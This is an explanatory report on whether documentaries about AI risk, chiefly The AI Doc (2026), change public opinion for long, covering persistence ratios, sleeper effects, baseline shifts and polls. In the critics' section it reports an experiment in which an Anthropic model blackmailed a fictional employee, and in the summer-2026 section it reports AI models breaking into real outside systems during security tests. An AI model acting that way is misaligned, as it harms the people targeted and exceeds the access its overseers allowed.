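# Do documentaries change what people believe about AI risk for long?

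## What it means for a film's effect to last

Makers of documentaries about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), such as *The AI Doc* (2026), want to change what the public believes about risks ranging from lost jobs to human extinction. A change in belief can affect an election only if it lasts until people vote. Social scientists have measured the influence of films on opinion since the 1930s, but they took many of their measurements on the day of the screening, which don't show whether any effect remained a month later. Experiments on other kinds of persuasion often have the same gap. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) describes the typical experiment, in which participants answer background questions, receive a message and report their opinions, all within a few minutes.

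### What a film can change

A film about AI risk can affect six things in a viewer. Knowledge covers facts such as how companies train AI systems or what researchers have warned about. Estimated probability is how likely the viewer says a catastrophe is. Concern is how much that prospect worries them, and priority is how they rank AI among other public problems. Policy support covers the laws and treaties they would back, and behavior covers actions such as writing to a legislator, giving money or voting differently.

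Polls show that people can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A documentary could therefore raise viewers' estimates of the probability a good deal without changing their votes. In an earlier poll by the research company YouGov, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, against 70% for nuclear weapons, and respondents ranked the possible causes of extinction somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern.

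In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so at least 13% supported the standards without sharing the concern. Because support for the standards is already at 86%, a film could raise it by at most 14 points.

Knowledge is also separate from attitudes. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, yet attitudes worsened in the last year of that period. People who call themselves knowledgeable might still fail a factual test. Behavior is probably the hardest of the six to observe, because surveys mostly record what people say they did or plan to do.

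### The treatment effect and the persistence ratio

The treatment effect of a film is the difference on some measure between people who saw the film and comparable people who did not, measured at the same time. The groups must be comparable because people choose what they watch. In the YouGov poll on causes of extinction, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. If AI users are more likely to buy a ticket for a film about AI, the audience is more worried than the public before the film starts, and simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would overstate the film's effect on worry. In a randomized experiment, people are randomly assigned to see the film or not, which makes the groups alike on average. The comparison group may watch a placebo film on an unrelated subject so that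 both groups go through the same routine.

The persistence ratio then measures how much of the effect is left:

persistence ratio = treatment effect at the later survey ÷ treatment effect right after the film

Coppock defines the ratio so that 1, or 100%, means the whole effect remains, 0 means none of it does, and anything above 1 means it has grown. His 18 experiments gave an overall figure of 44% after about ten days. These figures should be reported with the time elapsed. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) tested the effect of telling people where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on an issue. They also found about half of it remaining, but after only three days.

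The ratio describes groups and can hide what happens to individuals. Coppock imagines a study in which half the participants change by 1 point right away and are back at 0 by the later survey, while the other half change by 1 point only by the later survey. The average effect is 0.5 both times and the ratio is 1, though everyone who changed at first has changed back. Because the ratio divides the later effect by the first, it is also unreliable when the first effect is small. If a film moves opinion by half a point on a 100-point scale and the later survey finds a full point, the ratio is 200%, but both effects may be noise. The ratio is therefore worth computing only where the first effect was clear.

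Some participants never answer the second survey. Coppock calculates both effects only from people who answered both surveys, and so do Tappin and Hewitt, who kept 773 of the 854 people who finished their first survey. Otherwise, the ratio would mix the fading of an effect with a change in who is answering. The result therefore holds only for people who answered both surveys.

Chance can also make a film's effect seem to last longer than it does. Suppose random assignment happens to put a few more people who already worry about AI in the group that sees the film. Their answers inflate the effect measured that day, and because people tend to give similar answers months later, they inflate the later effect too. Researchers sometimes pool many studies and estimate persistence from how each study's later effect relates to its first. In *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think*, Gilbert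 and Himmelsbach (2026) show that if the surveys are about equally precise, this estimate is too high whenever people's answers are more stable over time than the effect is. They cite an average correlation of 0.51 between repeated answers in behavioral trials. With answers that stable, effects that keep 20% of their size would look more durable than they are.

### Why "no longer significant" does not mean "gone"

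A difference between two groups is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. If a film's effect is not significant at a follow-up survey, the data are consistent with no effect, but the true effect may still be well above zero.

Coppock objects to sorting effects into those that persist and those that do not by testing whether the later effect differs significantly from zero. One case he cites is an experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003), in which presenting a bill in terms of special interests raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, which was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71. The same reasoning could therefore be used to conclude that the effect had disappeared or that it had not faded at all. The persistence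 ratio, which shows that 58% of the original effect remained, is a better summary than either conclusion, though its margin of error is wide.

Only about half of the participants in that experiment completed the follow-up. Halving a sample widens the margin of error by roughly 40%, so an effect can lose its significance without shrinking. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, that one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two do not differ significantly from each other. To claim that an effect decayed, a researcher has to test whether the change itself is significant.

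A small lasting effect can also be worthwhile. *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?*, published in Education Next, argues that a school program's effect may drop below statistical significance and still be large enough to justify the program's cost. The same could be true of a film. If ten million people see it and two in every hundred have a lasting change of opinion, that is 200,000 people, but a follow-up survey of a few hundred viewers would very likely miss the change.

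### Four patterns over time

With a treatment effect from the day of the film and another from a later date, four patterns are possible.

| Pattern | Treatment effect right after the film | Treatment effect later | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Positive | Smaller | Between 0 and 1 |
| Stability | Positive | About the same | About 1 |
| Sleeper effect | Zero or small | Larger | Above 1, or undefined if the first effect is zero |
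| Backlash | Usually negative, though it may appear late | Varies | Misleading without the sign of each effect |

The effect of a persuasive message usually fades. Kumkale and Albarracín note in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* that a message generally has more impact the sooner researchers measure it. People forget what they heard, or they meet opposing arguments. Some of the initial effect may also have been a demand effect, meaning that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That pressure is weaker weeks later, so some of the apparent decay may not be a change in belief. Researchers also cannot tell from two surveys how the effect changed between them. An effect that halves within a week and then holds can look the same after three months as one that shrinks a little every day.

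Stability means that the treatment effect stays the same over time, even if viewers' own answers rise or fall.

A sleeper effect is one that grows after exposure. The classic account, which began with research on US Army films in the Second World War, involves a discounting cue, information that makes a message look untrustworthy. For example, someone might watch an alarming documentary about AI and then read that its backers had a stake in the argument. The arguments were good, but the viewer discounts them. Some months later, the viewer still remembers the arguments but no longer connects them with the reason for distrust, and is more persuaded than just after watching the film.

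Kumkale and Albarracín distinguish two kinds of sleeper effect in people who received a message with a discounting cue, meaning a reason to distrust it. In an absolute sleeper effect, these people's agreement rises by more than that of a group that saw no message. In a relative sleeper effect, they may only lose less agreement than people who got the same message from a trusted source, or gain only as much as the group without a message. Only the absolute version is a treatment effect that grows over time, and researchers have long disputed whether it exists. Coppock writes that attempts to document it have usually failed, while Kumkale and Albarracín, who pooled 72 experiments or data sets, found delayed gains in persuasion when the message and the cue both had a strong initial impact and the cue came after the message.

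Backlash, which older studies call a boomerang effect, is movement of an audience away from the view a message argues for. It is more prominent in popular accounts of persuasion than in the data. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) found none in three survey experiments, even under conditions that should in theory favor it. A backlash that wears off is easy to mistake for a sleeper effect, because in both cases viewers agree with the film more at the second survey than at the first. Comparing viewers with a group that saw no message distinguishes the two. If viewers started below that group and rose to its level, a backlash has worn off. If they started level with it and rose above it, the film had a sleeper effect. The persistence ratio alone doesn't show whether a backlash occurred, since an effect that goes from -8 to -2 has the same ratio,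 25%, as one that goes from 8 to 2.

### The moving baseline

An invented example shows why every survey needs to include the comparison group. Researchers randomly choose who sees a film, and they measure concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 100 before the film, right after it and three months later.

| Invented data: average concern | Before | Right after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
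| Viewers | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Comparison group | 30 | 32 | 39 |
| Treatment effect | 0 | 13 | 5 |

The treatment effect, which is the viewers' gain minus the comparison group's, fell from 13 points on the day to 5 points three months later, a persistence ratio of 38%. Viewers themselves were up 15 points on the day and still up 14 three months later, so a before-after study, which has no comparison group, would show that 93% of the change had lasted. The comparison group had risen by 9 points by then, perhaps because of news coverage, and viewers would presumably have risen by about as much without the film. This change over time in the views of people who never saw the film is called the moving baseline.

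A film's effect can fade even if viewers stay as worried as they were, because people who didn't see it may become just as worried. The comparison group is the best available estimate of what would have happened to viewers without the film, so if it catches up completely, viewers are now where they would have been anyway. Education Next discusses the same issue with preschool programs. In the invented case, the film mostly brought forward a change that was coming, which could still matter if a vote took place before the others caught up.

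The treatment effect alone does not show how the gap closed. If the comparison group had stayed at 32 and viewers had dropped to 37, the effect would also be 5 points and the ratio 38%, but the gap would have closed because viewers lost most of their new concern. The education researcher Drew Bailey told Education Week (2016) that people too often look only at the difference between the groups and ignore the path of each. If both groups lost 5 points of concern after the screening, viewers would be less worried than on the day they saw the film, but the film's effect would not have shrunk.

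The film may also affect people who haven't seen it, because viewers talk to friends and reviewers write about it. Education Next calls this spillover and describes it as probably a minor cause of fading effects in schools. Spillover is more likely with a widely discussed documentary, and any concern it spreads to the comparison group makes the film's effect look smaller than it is.

Baseline opinion about AI changes a lot. Gallup found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. The invented group changes faster than this, by 9 points in three months. In Australia, the share who think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*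 (2026).

People in a comparison group have also heard much of the argument already. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of respondents had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. An experiment with such people measures what one film adds to the news, which may be much less than its effect on an audience new to the subject.

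Background concern about AI also changes differently across groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Comparing a mostly liberal film audience with a mostly conservative group of non-viewers over those years would have shown a large and growing apparent effect, even if the film had changed no one's beliefs.

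## The AI Doc (2026) and public opinion since its release

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary by Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, whose earlier film *Navalny* won an Oscar. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in US cinemas on March 27. It later streamed on Peacock, and by mid-September it was also on Netflix, Amazon Prime and YouTube, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The Center, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology, promotes the film, and three of the Center's co-founders appear in it.

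### The film and the campaign around it

Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what AI will do to the world his child grows up in. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes roughly four rounds of interviews. Roher first talks to people who expect disaster, and they convince him. His wife asks him to find some hope, so he turns to the enthusiasts. He then looks for people who can help him steer between the two, though many of these clips come from interviews the audience has already seen. Finally, he decides that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power and goes to talk to them.

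The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt names most of the film's large cast in a critical Techdirt review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. The pessimists include Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, and the optimists include the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Timnit Gebru and Karen Hao, who are better known for their work on harms AI already causes, also appear. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic gave interviews. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never showed up. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, makes the call to action at the end, where a QR code sends viewers to a website.

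The film's message is that AI could be catastrophic or wonderful, and that public pressure can affect which it is. A viewer might leave more afraid of extinction but also more hopeful about medicine, and a survey with a single scale from "good" to "bad" could record no change.

The Center for Humane Technology's campaign page for *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide, a policy report called the AI Roadmap and membership in a campaign called the Human Movement. The campaign's seven principles include requiring companies to test AI products before releasing them and setting internationally agreed limits on AI. The September announcement also asks readers to share the film with five people and host a screening.

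Viewers who discuss the film a week later, or get emails from the campaign for months, hear the arguments again, which may slow the decay of any effect on their beliefs. Any lasting change would then come from the film and the campaign together. The campaign would also mainly reach viewers who liked the film enough to sign up.

### What the backers hope for

The Center ambitiously hopes for a moment that "permanently changes AI's trajectory", and expects this to happen through mass public pressure on law, culture and corporate incentives. Techdirt quotes Harris telling the Associated Press that he hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Social Dilemma* did for their subjects.

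Researchers surveyed audiences of *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), a documentary about climate change, and of *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war. *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary about social media, is harder to use as a comparison. Harris's remark includes no estimate of how much it changed anyone's mind, and a large audience would not show that it did. A later rise in distrust of social media companies would not be enough evidence either, because the film came out during a pandemic and a presidential election campaign, when those companies were in the news anyway.

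Neither the Center's announcement nor its campaign page includes a viewer count for *The AI Doc* or a survey of its viewers, either right after the film or months later.

### The critics

Most reviewers praised the film's range and its access to powerful people, and most of those who complained said Roher was too gentle with his interviewees. Weiss-Blatt goes further in Techdirt, arguing that the film presents fringe opinion and established expertise as equals and hides how extreme some of the speakers are. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and Leahy has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. Weiss-Blatt also reports that Harris's organization received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction from AI.

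She disputes three factual claims. The first concerns an experiment in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anyone taught it to do that, and Jeffrey Ladish, of the research group Palisade Research, answers that it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure until blackmail became its usual response. Both accounts could be true, since building a situation that leads to blackmail is different from training a model to commit it. But a viewer who hears only Ladish's answer would probably overestimate how spontaneous the behavior was.

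Leahy says in the film that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt answers that consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and liability law already cover AI. She is right that the comparison is misleading, though most of the laws she lists deal with what companies sell and how people use it, while Leahy was talking about development.

The third claim is Hao's warning that data centers could leave people short of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that a key water figure in Hao's book was 4,500 times too high, and that data centers in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year while golf courses used 29 billion. But the error was in the book, and a county total doesn't rule out a shortage in a particular town.

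Muldowney and Bender instead criticize Roher for accepting the claims of pessimists and enthusiasts alike, including one speaker's statement that AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Bender, a linguist, had agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. Both critics think the film hypes the technology even when it is frightening. A reviewer whom Weiss-Blatt quotes similarly compared the first half to "an overlong advertisement for the technology".

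The criticism could affect how long the film's influence lasts. For example, a viewer who learns of the reported $500,000 grant after seeing the film receives a discounting cue after the message, the order in which Kumkale and Albarracín found sleeper effects. That viewer might be skeptical in the first week and more persuaded some months later. But most viewers probably never read a hostile review, and there is no reason to expect a sleeper effect in them.

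### How many people saw it, and what a poll could detect

*The AI Doc* (2026) earned $1,271,825 in US cinemas, including $646,020 in its opening weekend, according to the box-office database The Numbers. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 admissions, or about one for every 2,500 of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States.

Streaming must have added to this, but it is unclear by how much. The Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people could now conveniently see the film, which describes how many people had access rather than how many watched. Access also had gaps. An Australian reader commented under the announcement that the film was not on Amazon Prime there and that the YouTube link did not work.

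The size of the audience limits how much a film can change a national poll. If people who have not seen it are unaffected,

change in the national figure = share of adults who saw the film × average effect on those who saw it

Suppose 5% of adults see a film and it raises the share of those viewers who are concerned about AI by 10 percentage points. The national figure then rises by 0.5 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, six times the change. The difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points, because both contain error.

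| Share of adults who saw the film | Number of people | Change in the national figure if viewers move 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (estimated cinema audience) | 106,000 | 0.004 points |
| 5% | 13.5 million | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 54 million | 2 points |
| 44% | 119 million | 4.4 points |

Only the last of these would reach the margin of error. Each poll would need about 77,000 respondents to shrink the margin on the difference to half a point, and pollsters very rarely interview that many people. Measuring whether the shift lasts is even harder. If half of the 0.5 points wore off over the following months, detecting that quarter-point drop would require samples four times as large, at more than 300,000 people each.

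The formula leaves out spillover from viewers to other people, which could make the national effect many times larger than the audience alone would produce. The Center is relying on spillover when it asks each viewer to share the film with five people. A film can also matter without changing average opinion. If 1% of the cinema audience wrote to a legislator, that would be about 1,000 letters, which a congressional office might notice even though the writers would be too few to show up in a poll.

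### Polls before and after the release

Several pollsters each asked the same question before and after the film came out. YouGov's question, the closest to the film's subject, is how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The wording is ambiguous, because one person may answer based on how likely extinction seems and another on how terrible it would be. Answers can still be compared over time as long as the wording stays the same.

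When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November, 43% were. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2026) found that it was 45% between March 31 and April 2, 2026, a few days after the film opened.

| YouGov interviews | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
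|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27 to December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| *Film opens in US cinemas, March 27, 2026* | | |
| March 31 to April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The 9-point rise from 2024 to 2026 is larger than chance would easily produce, but it is weak evidence that the film changed opinion. Only around 54,000 people had bought tickets in the opening weekend, and YouGov had already reported an increase in concern after March 2025, long before anyone could see the film. The 2026 figure was also no higher than in April 2023.

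The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the best-timed comparison. It interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, just before the cinema release, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Of these, 1,241 people took part both times, so its results don't depend much on who happened to answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these changes in the full samples:

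| Opinion | February to March | June to July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | -2.4 (-7.2 to +2.4) |
| So far the government has regulated AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (-2.1 to +7.2) |
| Against building new data centers nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes could be due to chance. Among the people interviewed twice, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with an interval from -5.1 to +2.3. Interviewing the same people again narrowed the uncertainty somewhat, but an effect of half a point in either direction would still be too small to detect. Neither survey included a question about extinction.

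Opposition to data centers did rise, by almost 12 points in four months. It is implausible that the film caused much of this rise, although it includes Hao's warning about water. Since 49% of adults were already opposed, at most 51% of a typical audience could have changed their minds. Even if the film had converted all of them, about 23% of adults, or 62 million people, would have had to see it by July to produce the whole rise.

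Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed on June 22-28, 2026, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, against 50% in 2025. Pew asks this question every year, and nearly all of the long-term increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 47% to 55% in the last year. Over Annenberg's two surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 53% to 47%. With only a little over 200 young respondents in each survey, the fall may be noise, but it gives no support to the idea that the film alarmed young people. Pew's question is also a poor measure of this film's effect, because a viewer who went in worried and came out both worried and hopeful would move to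 "equally concerned and excited", which would lower the headline figure.

Quinnipiac University Poll reported on September 30 that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which it described as little changed from its poll of March 30. The six months between the two reports included most of the film's cinema run, its streaming release and its first two weeks on Netflix. The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), but the March figure came out three days after the film opened, so the film can't explain that increase.

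Comparing answers to different pollsters' questions would exaggerate any rise in fear of extinction. The 73% whom Quinnipiac found concerned in September is 28 points above YouGov's 45% in April, but Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with than a question about AI ending the human race. The type of question also matters. In August 2025, when YouGov (2025) had people choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, only 16% included AI or robots.

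### The summer of 2026

The film's widest release also came in the middle of the year's most alarming AI news, a problem that a larger poll would not solve. It was on Netflix by September 15. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk.

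Quinnipiac opened its September release by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked the poll it covered, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, to warnings from industry figures. The article appeared on September 16, one day after the Center's announcement, so the interviews probably took place before many people had watched the film on Netflix. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of September 18-21, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. By then, respondents could have seen the film, read about the break-ins, heard about Coxon or done all three.

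Asking respondents whether they had seen the film would not settle whether it changed their views either, because people already frightened by the news may have looked for a documentary about it. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an October 8 interview with Roher and Harris, introduces the film alongside the AI-driven hacks since its release, so some people heard about both at once.

The film and the news may also have strengthened each other's effects. Someone who watched *The AI Doc* in April and had mostly forgotten it by July might have taken the break-ins more seriously than a neighbor who never saw it. This would be a sleeper effect, in which later events increased the film's influence months after the screening. National polls would not isolate this effect because they combine viewers with everyone else. Detecting it would take a study that assigned people to watch the film or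 a placebo film in the spring and surveyed both groups again after the summer.

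## AI risk videos, articles and a public talk, 2022 to 2026

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of that kind on *The AI Doc*, but several groups have tested shorter messages about AI risk, including news clips, articles, headlines and a public talk. In most of these tests, people gave higher odds of extinction or said they were more worried right after the message. The researchers did not ask again later, so the tests roughly measure the initial effect but give almost no information about how long it lasted.

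### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants were American and Dutch adults who signed up through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century before and after reading an article or watching a video about that danger. The articles and videos in *Paper Summary* include a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking and a video of Elon Musk titled "I Tried To Warn You".

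The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it about 4.8 points more than articles did. The Observatory also asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction. Afterwards, 40% of them added AI to the list or moved it higher, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the video or article. This is an easy result to get, since they had just spent several minutes on that subject.

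The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item (April 2023) | Rise in average estimate of extinction by AI | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 |
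| The Economist | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The two measures rank the items differently. The Fox News video raised the estimated probability about as much as The Economist did but raised concern only half as much. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, against 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to show it. On the list of extinction events, CNN moved 48% of its participants and Fox News about 30%, or roughly 24 people against 15, a gap that chance could produce.

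In a discussion of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, an Observatory author wrote that many people who are asked the probability question "just give a number", sometimes a high one, without seeing AI as an extinction risk. The Observatory therefore prefers the list, where AI appears only if participants think of it themselves.

The list also shows how the baseline moves. Before seeing any material, 6.9% of participants named AI in December 2022 and 12.3% did in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. The series has continued with about 300 Americans at a time. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The Observatory warns that the 34% means little by itself because some participants don't take the questions seriously, but a rise of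 10 points within a year would be unlikely by chance alone.

### A public talk at Harvard

The test closest to a documentary in length took place at Harvard on March 11, 2026, about two weeks before *The AI Doc* reached cinemas. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience questioned him for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

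Their average estimate that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose among seven ranges, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most people (61%) picked the same range both times.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
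|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

The drop among experts comes from two people, and a shift of a single range by each would be enough to produce it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better appreciate the counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values. That may be right, but two people are too few to establish it. The results for the relative newcomers are better evidence, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them.

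A simpler explanation for most of the pattern is that people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of people with a background in machine learning, supports this. Participants rated their agreement with several statements before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. If this explanation is right, a documentary would most affect viewers who are new to the subject, and there are fewer of them every year.

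The newcomers at Harvard also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. This might help the change last, since Coppock reasons that a strong argument may both change people's opinions and make them surer of those opinions. This is a guess, because nobody asked the audience again a month later.

### What these before-after studies cannot show

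The missing comparison group matters less here than it would after three months, because outside events hardly change opinion in an hour or less. But estimating the risk of human extinction makes people think about it, so they may give a different number the second time whatever they saw in between. Giving a comparison group a placebo video or article would show how much of the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first study came from the message.

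Demand effects are harder to deal with, because participants answered the same question about extinction right before and right after a message arguing that AI could cause it. At Harvard, the speaker was also a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, which anonymous polling reduces but doesn't remove.

The samples are also unusual. People who go out in the evening to hear about a book with that title are already interested. The Harvard audience's starting average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard question included the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers somewhat. Of about 180 people who attended, 40 answered only the first survey, and anyone who left early because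 the talk annoyed them would be among those 40. The Observatory's samples are closer to the public but lean left. A reader commented under its first summary that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and advised against drawing inferences without reweighting the answers.

The Observatory's only remark in its first summary on how long the effects last is that "about half of the measured effects tend to persist over time", and it admits that the study did not investigate this. The figure most likely comes from Coppock, who measured it after ten days. The Observatory omits the ten days, which makes it sound as if half the effect is permanent. Coppock's experiments also concerned subjects such as the minimum wage and capital punishment, and he picked four of the studies he replicated partly because they used text, since the videos from older experiments were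 sometimes no longer available. His half is a share of a treatment effect, while the Observatory's 6.8 points is a before-after change that may include a demand effect. So the best guess for those participants ten days later is a rise of 3.4 points or less, and there is no good basis for a guess about three months.

### Randomized tests

The largest randomized test of extinction messages used only headlines with short lead texts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines about AI as an existential threat, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the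 groups would differ only in content.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. These shifts are small, as one would expect from about a minute of reading, but they were measured against a comparison group, which makes them stronger evidence than anything in the Observatory's surveys. A demand effect is still possible, because someone who has just read five headlines about catastrophe knows what the survey is about.

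Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of AI companies argue. They found no consistent sign that it does. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

In a much smaller pilot, Noah C. Wilson randomly gave 100 people one of four texts on AI risk, which took about three minutes to read, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. All four texts were alarming, so the pilot could compare them with one another but couldn't test whether reading an alarming text raised concern more than reading something else. It found no significant difference between the four. Wilson also asked people to judge their own change instead of measuring their concern before and after, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives.

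In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) come closer to testing the effect of a documentary. They planned to show 1,500 people a video on how technology can replace workers, a video on how it can make workers more productive, or a placebo video about the Coase theorem, an economic idea about bargaining over property rights. They would then ask about jobs, regulation and taxes. The registration has no results yet, and it describes a single survey with all the questions after the video, so the experiment would measure only same-day effects. None of these randomized tests surveyed its participants again weeks later, and no published test of an AI extinction message seems to have done so.

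### Do extinction messages get people to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction will not mobilize the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They say people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They also point out that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, and that hardly anyone searched Google for "AI regulation" until news stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025.

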